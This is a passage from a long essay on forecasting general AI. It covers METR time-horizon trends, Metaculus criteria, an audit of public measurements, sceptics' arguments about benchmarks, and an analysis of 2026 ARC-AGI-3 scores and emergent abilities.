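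The forecast date depends just as much on the choice of target. A target of one year of work, or 2,000 hours, requires about eight and a half doublings, which moves the middle date from September 2027 to December 2028. METR's data don't show that either target amounts to AGI, so the forecaster has to make that judgment.

Published forecasts usually add further judgments. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated from version 1.1 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets, but still took the current pace to suggest a median of three years to AGI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that, by a "naive extrapolation" from METR's work at Anthropic, full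 recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, but added that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, deals with the problem of the target by writing detailed rules for what will count. Its stricter AGI question asks for a system that can do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can send images and audio
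- control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from instructions written for people
- score at least 75% on every subject in MMLU and 90% on average
- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first try

To meet the criteria of an easier question, an AI system must pass a simpler Turing test, solve puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, score well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

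Both questions require one unified system. It must, for example, be able to explain its answers in the exam or describe its progress on the car. Without this rule, a developer could meet the other requirements with the kind of bundle Goertzel worried about, such as a chatbot, a robot controller and a code generator that are packaged together but otherwise unconnected. The rule still leaves room for argument, because a language model that uses a separate robotics program for the car could probably describe what the program is doing.

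A rising index doesn't translate directly into a date, because the stricter question resolves only when a system meets all four conditions. MMLU has long been saturated, so further progress on exams can't make the question resolve sooner. The robot condition may depend on hardware and training that Epoch's benchmarks barely measure.

Sarma and colleagues nonetheless report that AGI forecasts based on capability thresholds, like those of Metaculus, had shortened from 50 years to about five as of 2025, even where robotics was a requirement. They treat the direction shared by surveys, markets and computing-based models as a real signal. The exact dates are less reliable, since rewording a survey question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of AGI stays the same.

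### What an audit found in the public record

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the public measurements of 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 27 are closed and 35 have weights that anyone can download.

Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Companies with closed models often don't disclose their compute, and 19 of the 27 closed systems lacked an estimate, including every closed release from 2026. All the open systems had an estimate, but METR had measured none of them. Some forecasts first estimate how much capability a given amount of compute produces, which requires both numbers for the same systems, and then project how fast compute will grow. With seven old and unrepresentative cases, a forecaster can fit a trend but can't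 tell whether compute, better algorithms or better data produced the rise. The forecaster also has to extrapolate that trend to the newest closed models, which are the ones the forecast is about.

Costa also counted the sources of the 71 quantitative results and found that METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of them, or 73.2%. Because the shares were so unequal, Costa calculated that the record was equivalent to only 1.85 equally used sources. Having 52 results from one programme reduces the random error around a trend, but it can't reveal a mistake that affects all of them. If METR's human completion times for long tasks were twice what they should be, every long horizon would also be twice its true length, and the forecast date would be too early by one doubling time, or about four months. If the error grew with task length, the growth rate would be wrong too, and forecasts further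 ahead would be less accurate. The confidence interval around the fitted line doesn't account for either error.

The third problem arises when testers revise a benchmark. Costa compared the horizons of seven systems under versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's tasks, using a logarithmic scale on which each doubling counts as one step. If the new version had changed every horizon by the same percentage, the line relating the two sets of results would have a slope of 1. Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling under the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings under the new one.

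Under METR's new tasks, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower horizons for the old models and higher ones for the newer models make the growth trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are probably drawn from a slightly different range of difficulty.

The revision shifts a dated forecast just as a change in the speed of progress would. Under version 1.0, Opus 4.5 is at 289 minutes and the doubling time since 2023 is 165 days, so the trend reaches the month-long target in March 2028. Under version 1.1, it reaches the target in September 2027, half a year earlier, although the models are the same. Someone who combined version 1.0 scores for older models with version 1.1 scores for newer ones could also mistake part of the revision for an acceleration.

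The slope is uncertain. The same calculation on the table METR published in January gives about 1.26, and METR corrected a mistake in its estimates in March. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a slope of 1.1 would take about 31 shared systems instead of seven. The choice of scale can matter more than the number of systems. For six models that took both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 on the scale behind Epoch's S-shaped curve, which would suggest a simple shift in difficulty. With plain percentages it was 1.31, which would suggest a change in the rate of progress.

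Costa chose the audit's 62 systems partly because a compute forecast needed them, so the percentages describe only this collection, not all of AI research. Companies may also have much denser private records. Costa leaves open the possibility of forecasting and asks forecasters to publish the target, the benchmark version, the harness, the link between versions and a plan for checking predictions against later results.

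### The forecasters' reply

Forecasters can answer the first finding by leaving compute out of their forecasts. Epoch and METR plot capability against release dates, which are public for every model, and Costa accepts that such a forecast can be useful. But forecasters can't use a calendar trend to predict what would happen if the growth of computing power slowed.

The ECI also partly addresses the other two findings. It draws on 41 benchmarks instead of one programme, and it links them through shared models instead of treating scores from different tests as equivalent. Ho and colleagues designed it partly to detect rapid accelerations. Its links can still be weak where few models overlap, as they were for Model B in the example above. But one flawed revision should do less damage to it than to a trend based on a single set of tasks.

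One can also reply that the revision changed the estimated speed of progress but not its direction. Horizons grew exponentially under both versions, and most of METR's new estimates fell within the old intervals. Either version is enough to tell whether models are improving quickly, but the difference between them matters when forecasting whether something will happen in 2027 or 2028.

The best defence of this view is that researchers can test trends against later results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, predicted the later data, and repeated this as each new result came in. On three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizons, curves that allowed for acceleration made better predictions. The best predictions came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, with the reasoning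 line two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which are the easiest areas for developers to train models on because a computer can check the answers.

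In these checks, Epoch judged its curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead and tested none beyond a year, while AGI forecasts often look several years ahead. Over longer periods, the trend may break. Epoch's line for non-reasoning models, extended to November 2026, reaches only about 146. The actual record was 174, a difference of two years' progress at the new rate. Reasoning models made that forecast far too low. If the methods behind the current trend stop producing easy gains, a forecast based on today's line could be too high by as much.

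## The view that benchmark gains are not steps toward general AI

Forecasts based on trends assume that rising scores lead toward general AI. Some researchers doubt this, and their doubts come in three versions:

- No continuum runs from specialised systems to general ones, so better specialised systems bring AGI no closer.
- A continuum exists, but benchmarks don't measure where a system is on it.
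- General intelligence isn't a single thing, so a measure of progress has nothing to measure.

Critics often move between these claims, which don't fit together well. Better benchmarks would solve the problem only if the continuum exists. Anyone who thinks AGI has no clear meaning can't also say that today's models are far from it.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, wrote about a "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been moving along a continuum toward AI since their first programs, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing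 on the moon.

A monkey that climbs a tree gets higher, and a taller tree would take it higher still, but it is a mistake to assume that climbing can take it the rest of the way to the moon. Monkeys would climb trees just as often whether or not trees led to the moon, so a climb of any height has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence that trees lead there.

Mitchell points out that people described Deep Blue, Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps toward general AI. Much of her evidence is a history of approaches that succeeded early and then stalled. In the 1980s, for example, companies adopted expert systems, which applied rules that human specialists had written. These systems often failed in new situations because the specialists also relied on common sense that they had never put into the rules.

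Dreyfus and Mitchell both name common sense as the main obstacle. Mitchell includes in it basic knowledge of space, time, causes, objects and other living things, along with the ability to form abstract concepts and draw analogies. In 2021 she wrote that no one yet knew how to give machines these abilities.

The argument exposes a missing premise, but it doesn't prove that benchmark gains are not steps toward general AI, because some early results do lead to later advances. In 1958 the US Navy expected the perceptron, a simple neural network, to grow into a computer that could walk, talk, see and write. That was wildly premature, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problems. Yet the perceptron was a forerunner of today's deep neural networks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin,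 Graziul and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers neglected such networks for decades, for reasons that proved misguided, while industry put its money into expert systems. Results at the time were a poor guide to which approaches would work.

Sceptics can also be wrong about the obstacles. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, ridiculed the idea that a computer-controlled arm couldn't move fast enough to play ping-pong. That obstacle is specific, so it is easy to test. Common sense is a much vaguer obstacle, so a sceptic can always say that a machine still lacks it.

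### Whether language models break the pattern

To refute the claim that there is no continuum between narrow and general AI, researchers would have to start with a system trained for one task, improve it using much the same methods and end up with broad abilities. Language models come close, since their basic training task is to predict the next word, but they now write software, summarise books and play unfamiliar games.

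In January 2026, the writer Robin Sloan concluded that "generality has been achieved" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sloan argues that developers trained each earlier landmark system, from the perceptron to the protein-folding program AlphaFold, for a particular purpose, whereas language models gained abilities far beyond what they were trained for. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, also thinks that expert-level competence across many tasks is enough for general intelligence, even if it is uneven, since we don't require physicists to make a Nobel-winning discovery before we call them intelligent.

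It is hard to tell how much of this breadth comes from predicting text. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (June 2026), Mitchell explains that developers give language models further training in conversation, programming and mathematics, and that AI companies employ thousands of people to provide feedback. *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that as systems learn more, the human contribution moves rather than shrinks, mostly to places "our instruments do not record". A benchmark score, for instance, doesn't show how many people wrote practice examples for that kind of task. Franco and colleagues also suspect that we can't tell from benchmark curves whether the recent acceleration is a change in kind or only in budget.

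Hidden tests avoid part of this problem. OpenAI couldn't have trained GPT-6 Astra on each of ARC Prize's hidden games, though it could have used similar ones. Astra's near-perfect score is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that every new task needs its own engineering. The games also require some of what Mitchell calls common sense, such as basic knowledge of objects and the ability to work out abstract rules, but they require little knowledge of other people.

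A weaker version of the first-step argument still holds, which is that any particular method may have a ceiling. For example, language models without reasoning training were improving too slowly to reach the scores of today's reasoning models on Epoch AI's index. But the reasoning models were language models with an extra kind of training, so the earlier models were a step toward them. The best evidence against a ceiling would be developers using existing methods to overcome an obstacle that sceptics had named in advance.

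### Why a finite benchmark may not represent a general ability

Even if there is a continuum, benchmarks may be the wrong way to measure it. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no fixed dataset can measure a general ability such as understanding language. The paper sets AGI aside, but if its argument holds for language alone, it should apply even more strongly to general intelligence.

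Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The rooms include a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

Raji and colleagues think the choice of what goes into "general" benchmarks is fairly arbitrary. GLUE, a test of "general language understanding", began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of its creators' colleagues. Its creators rejected some because of licensing problems or complicated formats, or because models already did too well, and kept eight or nine tasks, all in English. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, was meant to cover the world of objects, but 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

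Despite such limits, Microsoft announced in 2021 that beating the human score on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, was "an important milestone toward general AI". Mitchell blames the names of benchmarks for some of these claims. A model that beats people on a "reading comprehension" dataset soon leads to headlines that computers read better than people, although the dataset tests only a very limited version of reading.

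Raji and colleagues also object to averaging scores from different tasks. They point out, following the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, that 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which wild mushrooms to eat. Ten extra percentage points can matter a great deal on one task and hardly at all on another.

"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" argues that a bigger benchmark wouldn't help, just as adding rooms wouldn't complete a museum meant to hold everything in the world. It recommends keeping benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks and studying broad abilities in other ways, such as building tests systematically around one skill, analysing a system's errors, or removing parts of the system to see what each contributes.

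But a finite test can still support general conclusions. A poll of a thousand people can represent a country because the pollster can sample from a known population, whereas nobody has a list of everything that understanding language involves. A driving test works because people who can handle the test route can usually handle other roads. The objection is therefore strongest when a benchmark's makers can't say what their tasks are a sample of, or why success on them should predict success elsewhere.

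*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of what they were testing or no definition, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to test.

Branford and Kraft also describe a 2025 framework by Wallach and colleagues for checking validity. It separates a loose concept, a precise version of that concept, the test and the resulting scores. "Mathematical ability", for example, might mean getting right answers in a particular product or solving problems the way people do. Testers have to choose one meaning before they can check whether the test measures it.

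Commercial interests make such checks more important. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's difficult mathematics benchmark. The two organisations kept their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

The claim that benchmarks miss general ability would be much less convincing if scores reliably predicted how models do on very different tasks that testers choose after training. Researchers would then have a reason to trust the benchmarks even without a complete theory of general ability.

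### Whether there is one thing to measure

The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Gopnik thinks different mental abilities can be in tension with each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but aren't good at long-term planning. If she is right, one system may be better at learning and another at planning, without either being more intelligent overall.

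*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) uses a similar idea to explain why experts reach opposite verdicts. One extensive study called GPT-4 an early, incomplete AGI, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that current systems weren't even as smart as a house cat. Nguyen thinks the study was about performance and LeCun was talking about reasoning and planning. The disagreement would be easier to untangle if each aspect of intelligence had its own name.

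"General" is just as ambiguous. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of it in machine learning, including doing many predefined tasks, being trainable for any task, handling unfamiliar data and accepting many kinds of input. A model that accepts text, sound and pictures is general in the last of these senses even if it fails on all unfamiliar data.

If general intelligence isn't one thing, different abilities should often improve separately or at each other's expense. So far, many have improved together. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain of the AGI Score, and Epoch AI's index summarises many benchmarks with one number per model. This is only moderate evidence against Gopnik's view, because developers work on many abilities at once. A better test would be to train a model on one ability and see whether apparently unrelated ones improve. If they regularly did,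 that would suggest there is something general to measure.

### The case against AGI as a target

Even a good measure of general ability wouldn't need AGI as its endpoint. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because an explosion is unmistakable and the bomb had immediate consequences. They expect AGI to be neither unmistakable nor immediately consequential, because no particular level of ability has special significance and general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through the economy.

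They sort definitions of AGI into three groups and find a serious flaw in each:

- **Effects on the world.** The definition in OpenAI's charter, based on economically valuable work, is one example. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run experiments on people, so this isn't a property of the system alone.
- **Internal workings.** Some researchers require a system to understand causes or learn skills as people do. These processes are hard to observe, and developers can build systems that pass substitutes such as the Turing test without having them.
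- **Behaviour on tests.** Developers can raise benchmark scores without making a system more useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will be able to recognise AGI only after seeing its effects. Their view would look weaker if the economy changed suddenly soon after models reached some identifiable level of ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement could have sudden effects, and want early warning of it. But they argue that definitions of AGI don't provide that warning, since a system could meet one without being close to improving itself, or the reverse. METR's study of Anthropic is closer to what they want, because it measured how fast the company's models were improving rather than how close they were to AGI. Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Narayanan and Kapoor have also helped write a proposal for measuring the reliability of AI agents separately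 from their accuracy.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further, arguing that researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's main goal. They say the term creates an illusion of agreement and hides choices about values. They cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, which is very different from the charter's definition. They also doubt that ARC Prize's tests do more good than harm, because in practice companies compete on them as they do on other leaderboards.

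Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the field needs many specific goals instead of one, and that the term "AGI" would encourage hype however carefully researchers defined it. They admit that they can't rule out a better definition as an alternative. Their concerns are a good reason to use more precise language, but researchers still need to measure breadth, because a government or an employer may want to know how many kinds of work a model can do without help.

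### How the sceptics have responded to 2026

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (February 2026), Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro responded to a paper by Chen and colleagues that said AGI had already arrived. Marcus and his co-authors say much of the case for this rests on benchmarks, which test specific abilities under controlled conditions. They accuse their opponents of replacing the original idea of generality with economic value or test scores.

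Others accuse the sceptics of moving the goalposts. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes this accusation, citing the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Both accusations may be fair. Either side could answer the one against it by saying beforehand which results would change its mind.

Mitchell's recent criticism is mainly that AI's abilities are uneven. In *Jagged Intelligence*, she grants that AI has won mathematics medals, helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, and helped improve weather forecasts. But, unlike most people, a model may solve one problem and fail at another that looks almost the same.

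One of Mitchell's examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190, yet every model tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions. Mitchell also describes a neural network that was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one.

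These examples show how a high score can mislead. But the skin-lesion study dates from 2018 and Apple's results from 2025, so neither shows how often the leading models of late 2026 make such mistakes.

In the interview *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), Mitchell agreed with LeCun that individual people often aren't very general. She thinks human generality comes more from living among other people than from individual intelligence. This complicates the usual comparison between one model and one person. She also said she didn't think language models yet had the internal models of the world they would need to deal with novelty.

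By August 2026, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she was arguing that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She proposed six principles for better assessment and suggested adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. The episode uses Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, as a cautionary example. Hans was responding to unintentional cues from his questioners and failed when they didn't know the answer.

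All these comments came before ARC Prize reported Astra's near-perfect score in September. ARC Prize could run a similar control on its games by adding irrelevant objects or changing the colours without changing the rules. If Astra's score fell sharply and people's scores didn't, that would support Mitchell's suspicion that models often succeed for the wrong reasons. If Astra did just as well, such shortcuts would be a much less likely explanation for its success.

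## Whether general ability appears gradually or suddenly

In March 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5%. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the Standard harness, the plain interface that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. Low early scores show roughly where a system stands and how fast it is improving if ability grows gradually. But if ability appears only when the last missing part is in place, early scores stay near zero whether or not the approach is sound.

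### Smoke without an alarm, and worse versions first

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a 1960s experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors in the room ignored it, only 10% did. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to react, and he expects no result in AI to have that effect before AGI arrives.

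He accepts that there will be signs that general AI is approaching, but argues that experts will read them differently until very late, partly because they judge how far off a feat is by how hard it would be with their current tools. At one conference, he asked a panel for the least impressive feat they were confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, one panelist named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can identify what a pronoun refers to. A few months later there was a breakthrough on that test, though the score was still below 80%.

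Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the technology itself. If many people are trying to build a powerful AI and a worse one would be nearly as valuable, someone will probably build the worse one first. That version may cost more, run more slowly, make more mistakes or do fewer things. Christiano expressed this as a checkable forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

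One objection to the gradual view is that evolution went quite quickly from something like a chimpanzee to a species that builds rockets. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so they are much worse at it than they might have been. AI developers select for useful abilities throughout development, so they shouldn't miss such a large gain.

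Goertzel and Wigmore's imaginary design is a harder case for the view that general ability appears gradually, because a system with eight of its ten parts is dramatically worse than the finished one. But a developer can also build a system with cruder versions of all ten parts, and that system can improve gradually.

Yudkowsky and Christiano could both be right, because worse versions of a general AI system could come first while people still disagree about what they mean. Christiano also doesn't say in his argument how long the worse versions will be around, and a few months may be too short for anyone to act on them.

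### The ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026

The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. About two weeks after that model came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Faisal reports the latest figure, 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, from ARC Prize's December results.

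| Month (2026) | Model with the best score | Standard harness score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in its general results table. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 81.2% figure, because the table includes scores from harnesses adapted to one company's models, such as GPT-6's 99.95%.

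OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The table covers hidden games, so the comparison is rough, but the best models seem to have crossed the range of ordinary human scores in about six weeks.

The harness changed once during the series. GPT and Gemini models had been replying with only a move, which left them no notes to use on the next turn. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the foundation rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, to say explicitly that context would carry forward. The foundation didn't retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000.

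This makes OpenAI's early progress hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% with the old prompt and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the new one, but some of the difference may come from the prompt. Scores for Anthropic's models are easier to compare because the models were already writing out their reasoning before the prompt changed. Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% with the old prompt, and Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% with the new one. Less than eight weeks later, Opus 5 scored 30.2%, also with the new prompt, so the prompt change can't explain the rise from 1.5%.

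Testing budgets grew too. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* caps spending at $10,000 a run, but ARC Prize spent $26,098 on the run in which Astra scored 62.7%. A tighter budget might have ended that run earlier. But spending alone doesn't explain the score, since Astra cost $49,791 to test with its reasoning switched off and scored only 35.2%.

The policy also specifies a single run, with no averaging. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it used, and it scored lower with a little reasoning than with none. That odd result is a reason not to give much weight to a gap of a few points. The scores also show how much a record depends on which settings ARC Prize has time to try. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on these games at only one level of effort.

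A stronger model than the table shows may also have existed in June. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports an ARC Prize figure of around 20% for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, eight days after Opus 4.8 set its record of 1.5%. If the figure applies to Fable 5, part of the July jump came from a delay in measurement.

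### How scoring can turn steady improvement into a jump

ARC-AGI-3 squares a system's efficiency on each level, so an agent that gradually needs fewer moves sees most of its gains late.

| Actions, as a multiple of the human number | Efficiency | Score after squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 4% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 1.25 | 80% | 64% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

As the efficiency column rises by 30, 30 and then 20 points, the score rises by 21, 39 and then 36. momom2 complains that this makes the test most informative only when a system approaches human performance.

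But squaring can't account for the whole rise. The best model in March had completed at most an eighth of the levels, by weight, while Astra must have completed at least 62.7% to get its score. Even a test that ignored efficiency would therefore have shown a rise of at least 50 percentage points in six months.

The order of the levels matters more. A player must clear each level to reach the next, and later levels carry more weight. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that every game has six levels, that a model clears each level it reaches with probability p, and that it plays as efficiently as a person when it does:

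expected score = (p + 2p² + 3p³ + 4p⁴ + 5p⁵ + 6p⁶) ÷ 21

A model with a 50% chance of passing each level would score about 9%, and one with a 90% chance would score 64%. The six record scores imply chances of about 9%, 20%, 47%, 74%, 89% and 95%. The first increase, from 9% to 20%, more than doubled the chance of passing a level but raised the published score by one point. With each record after the first, the odds of passing a level were between two and four times what they had been.

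On this reading, the models improved at a fairly even rate from one record to the next, but the first steps didn't show up in the scores. Progress in July was still fast, since two of the records came about two weeks apart. The percentages are only illustrative, because games aren't equally hard and levels aren't independent. Choosing the right scale afterwards can also make almost any curve look smooth. For someone who needs a model to finish a whole game, the relevant measure is the one that shows a sudden jump.

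### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar argument about language models a few years earlier. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. For instance, versions of GPT-3 scored near zero on simple arithmetic as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

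Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five symbols and earns credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each symbol right 50% of the time scores 3%, while one at 80% per symbol scores 33% and one at 95% scores 77%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, GPT-3's improvement looked smooth. They also found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. By choosing harsh metrics, they made abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image-recognition networks too.

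Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, but they pointed out that some multiple-choice tasks also showed jumps.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plotted performance against a model's error in predicting text rather than model size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until this error fell below a threshold. The threshold remained under smoother scoring, so scoring rules don't explain every jump.

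In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues looked for early signs of a jump in ability. They took small models that scored no better than chance on a task and gave them extra training on that task. The jump then appeared in smaller models, and the size of the shift helped predict when larger models would manage the task without the extra training. In some cases the forecast worked for models with up to four times as much training compute. Extra training can therefore reveal signs of an ability that a model's ordinary scores don't show.

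### Whether other measures jumped too

Epoch AI's index rose at about double its usual pace between Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, but it did not jump suddenly as scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games did. If general ability had arrived suddenly that summer, broad measures like this index should have jumped too.

A modest rise on the index can correspond to a steep rise on a single test. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope in Epoch's formula as the older ARC-AGI puzzles, and a difficulty that fitted Astra's score of 62.7%, the formula would predict 28% for Fable 5 and 83% for Fable 5.2. On the index, Fable 5 is about seven points below Astra and Fable 5.2 is five points above it. Their reported scores on ARC-AGI-3 are around 20% and 81.2%. The steep climb from June onward therefore looks much like ordinary progress as models reach the difficulty level of one test.

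The same curve fits the spring results poorly. It predicts 3% for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, but the best score in March 2026 was 0.5%. The March models may have lacked something that the index barely measures, or the old prompt and harness may have lowered their scores. The curve is also weak evidence because it relies on only three models and a slope taken from elsewhere. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties Fable 5.2 on the index, but Faisal reports only 70.3% for it in the Standard harness.

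Scores on ARC Prize's older test, ARC-AGI-2, did not predict the gap between GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 on its new one. GPT-5.6 scored slightly higher on ARC-AGI-2, with 92.5% to Opus 5's 90.4%, but Opus 5 did nearly four times as well on the new test. ARC-AGI-2 was already close to saturated by July.

Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, is a closer comparison. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 also improved on Opus 4.8 on Witness, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3, and that it only tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Some of July's leap therefore seems to have been specific to ARC Prize's games.

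### What the failed games showed in May

When the best scores were still below 1%, the foundation looked at how the models were losing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays and reasoning traces. Staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. (GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the official test, so its traces came from a separate run.)

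The most common failure was to notice what a move did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated a container by its fourth step and the key that poured paint by its sixth, but it never used them together to copy the target picture. Both models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted moves testing the wrong rules.

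A third failure was winning a level without understanding the game. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions based on the mistaken premise that a click teleported its character. The first level was forgiving enough for this to work, but the second required pushing and matching shapes, and the model kept clicking on targets. ARC Prize therefore warns that early levels are a "noisy signal" of comprehension.

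The two models scored similarly but had different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory, often a wrong one, and acted on it with confidence. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to commit to it. In the mirror game ar25, it identified the reflection but then kept raising the possibility that the game was Pong.

These replays were a better warning than the scores. They showed that the models could already see the effects of their moves and sometimes form the right hypothesis, but lacked a way to reduce their observations to a correct rule and keep using it. A reader in May could have taken this as a sign either that success was one improvement away or that the models had a basic defect. The analysis gave no way to choose between the two, which is close to the situation Yudkowsky describes.

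Better evidence was available by June. Opus 4.7 needed 136 actions to finish the first level of ar25 and never stated the rule, while Opus 4.8 stated it by the fifth frame and finished in 24 actions. In another game, Opus 4.7 hadn't identified which object it controlled after 295 actions, while Opus 4.8 cleared three levels. ARC Prize noted that Opus 4.8 then spent about 490 actions on the fourth level, cycling through five theories that contradicted one another. The overall score rose by little more than one point from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, even though the way the model played had changed a great deal.

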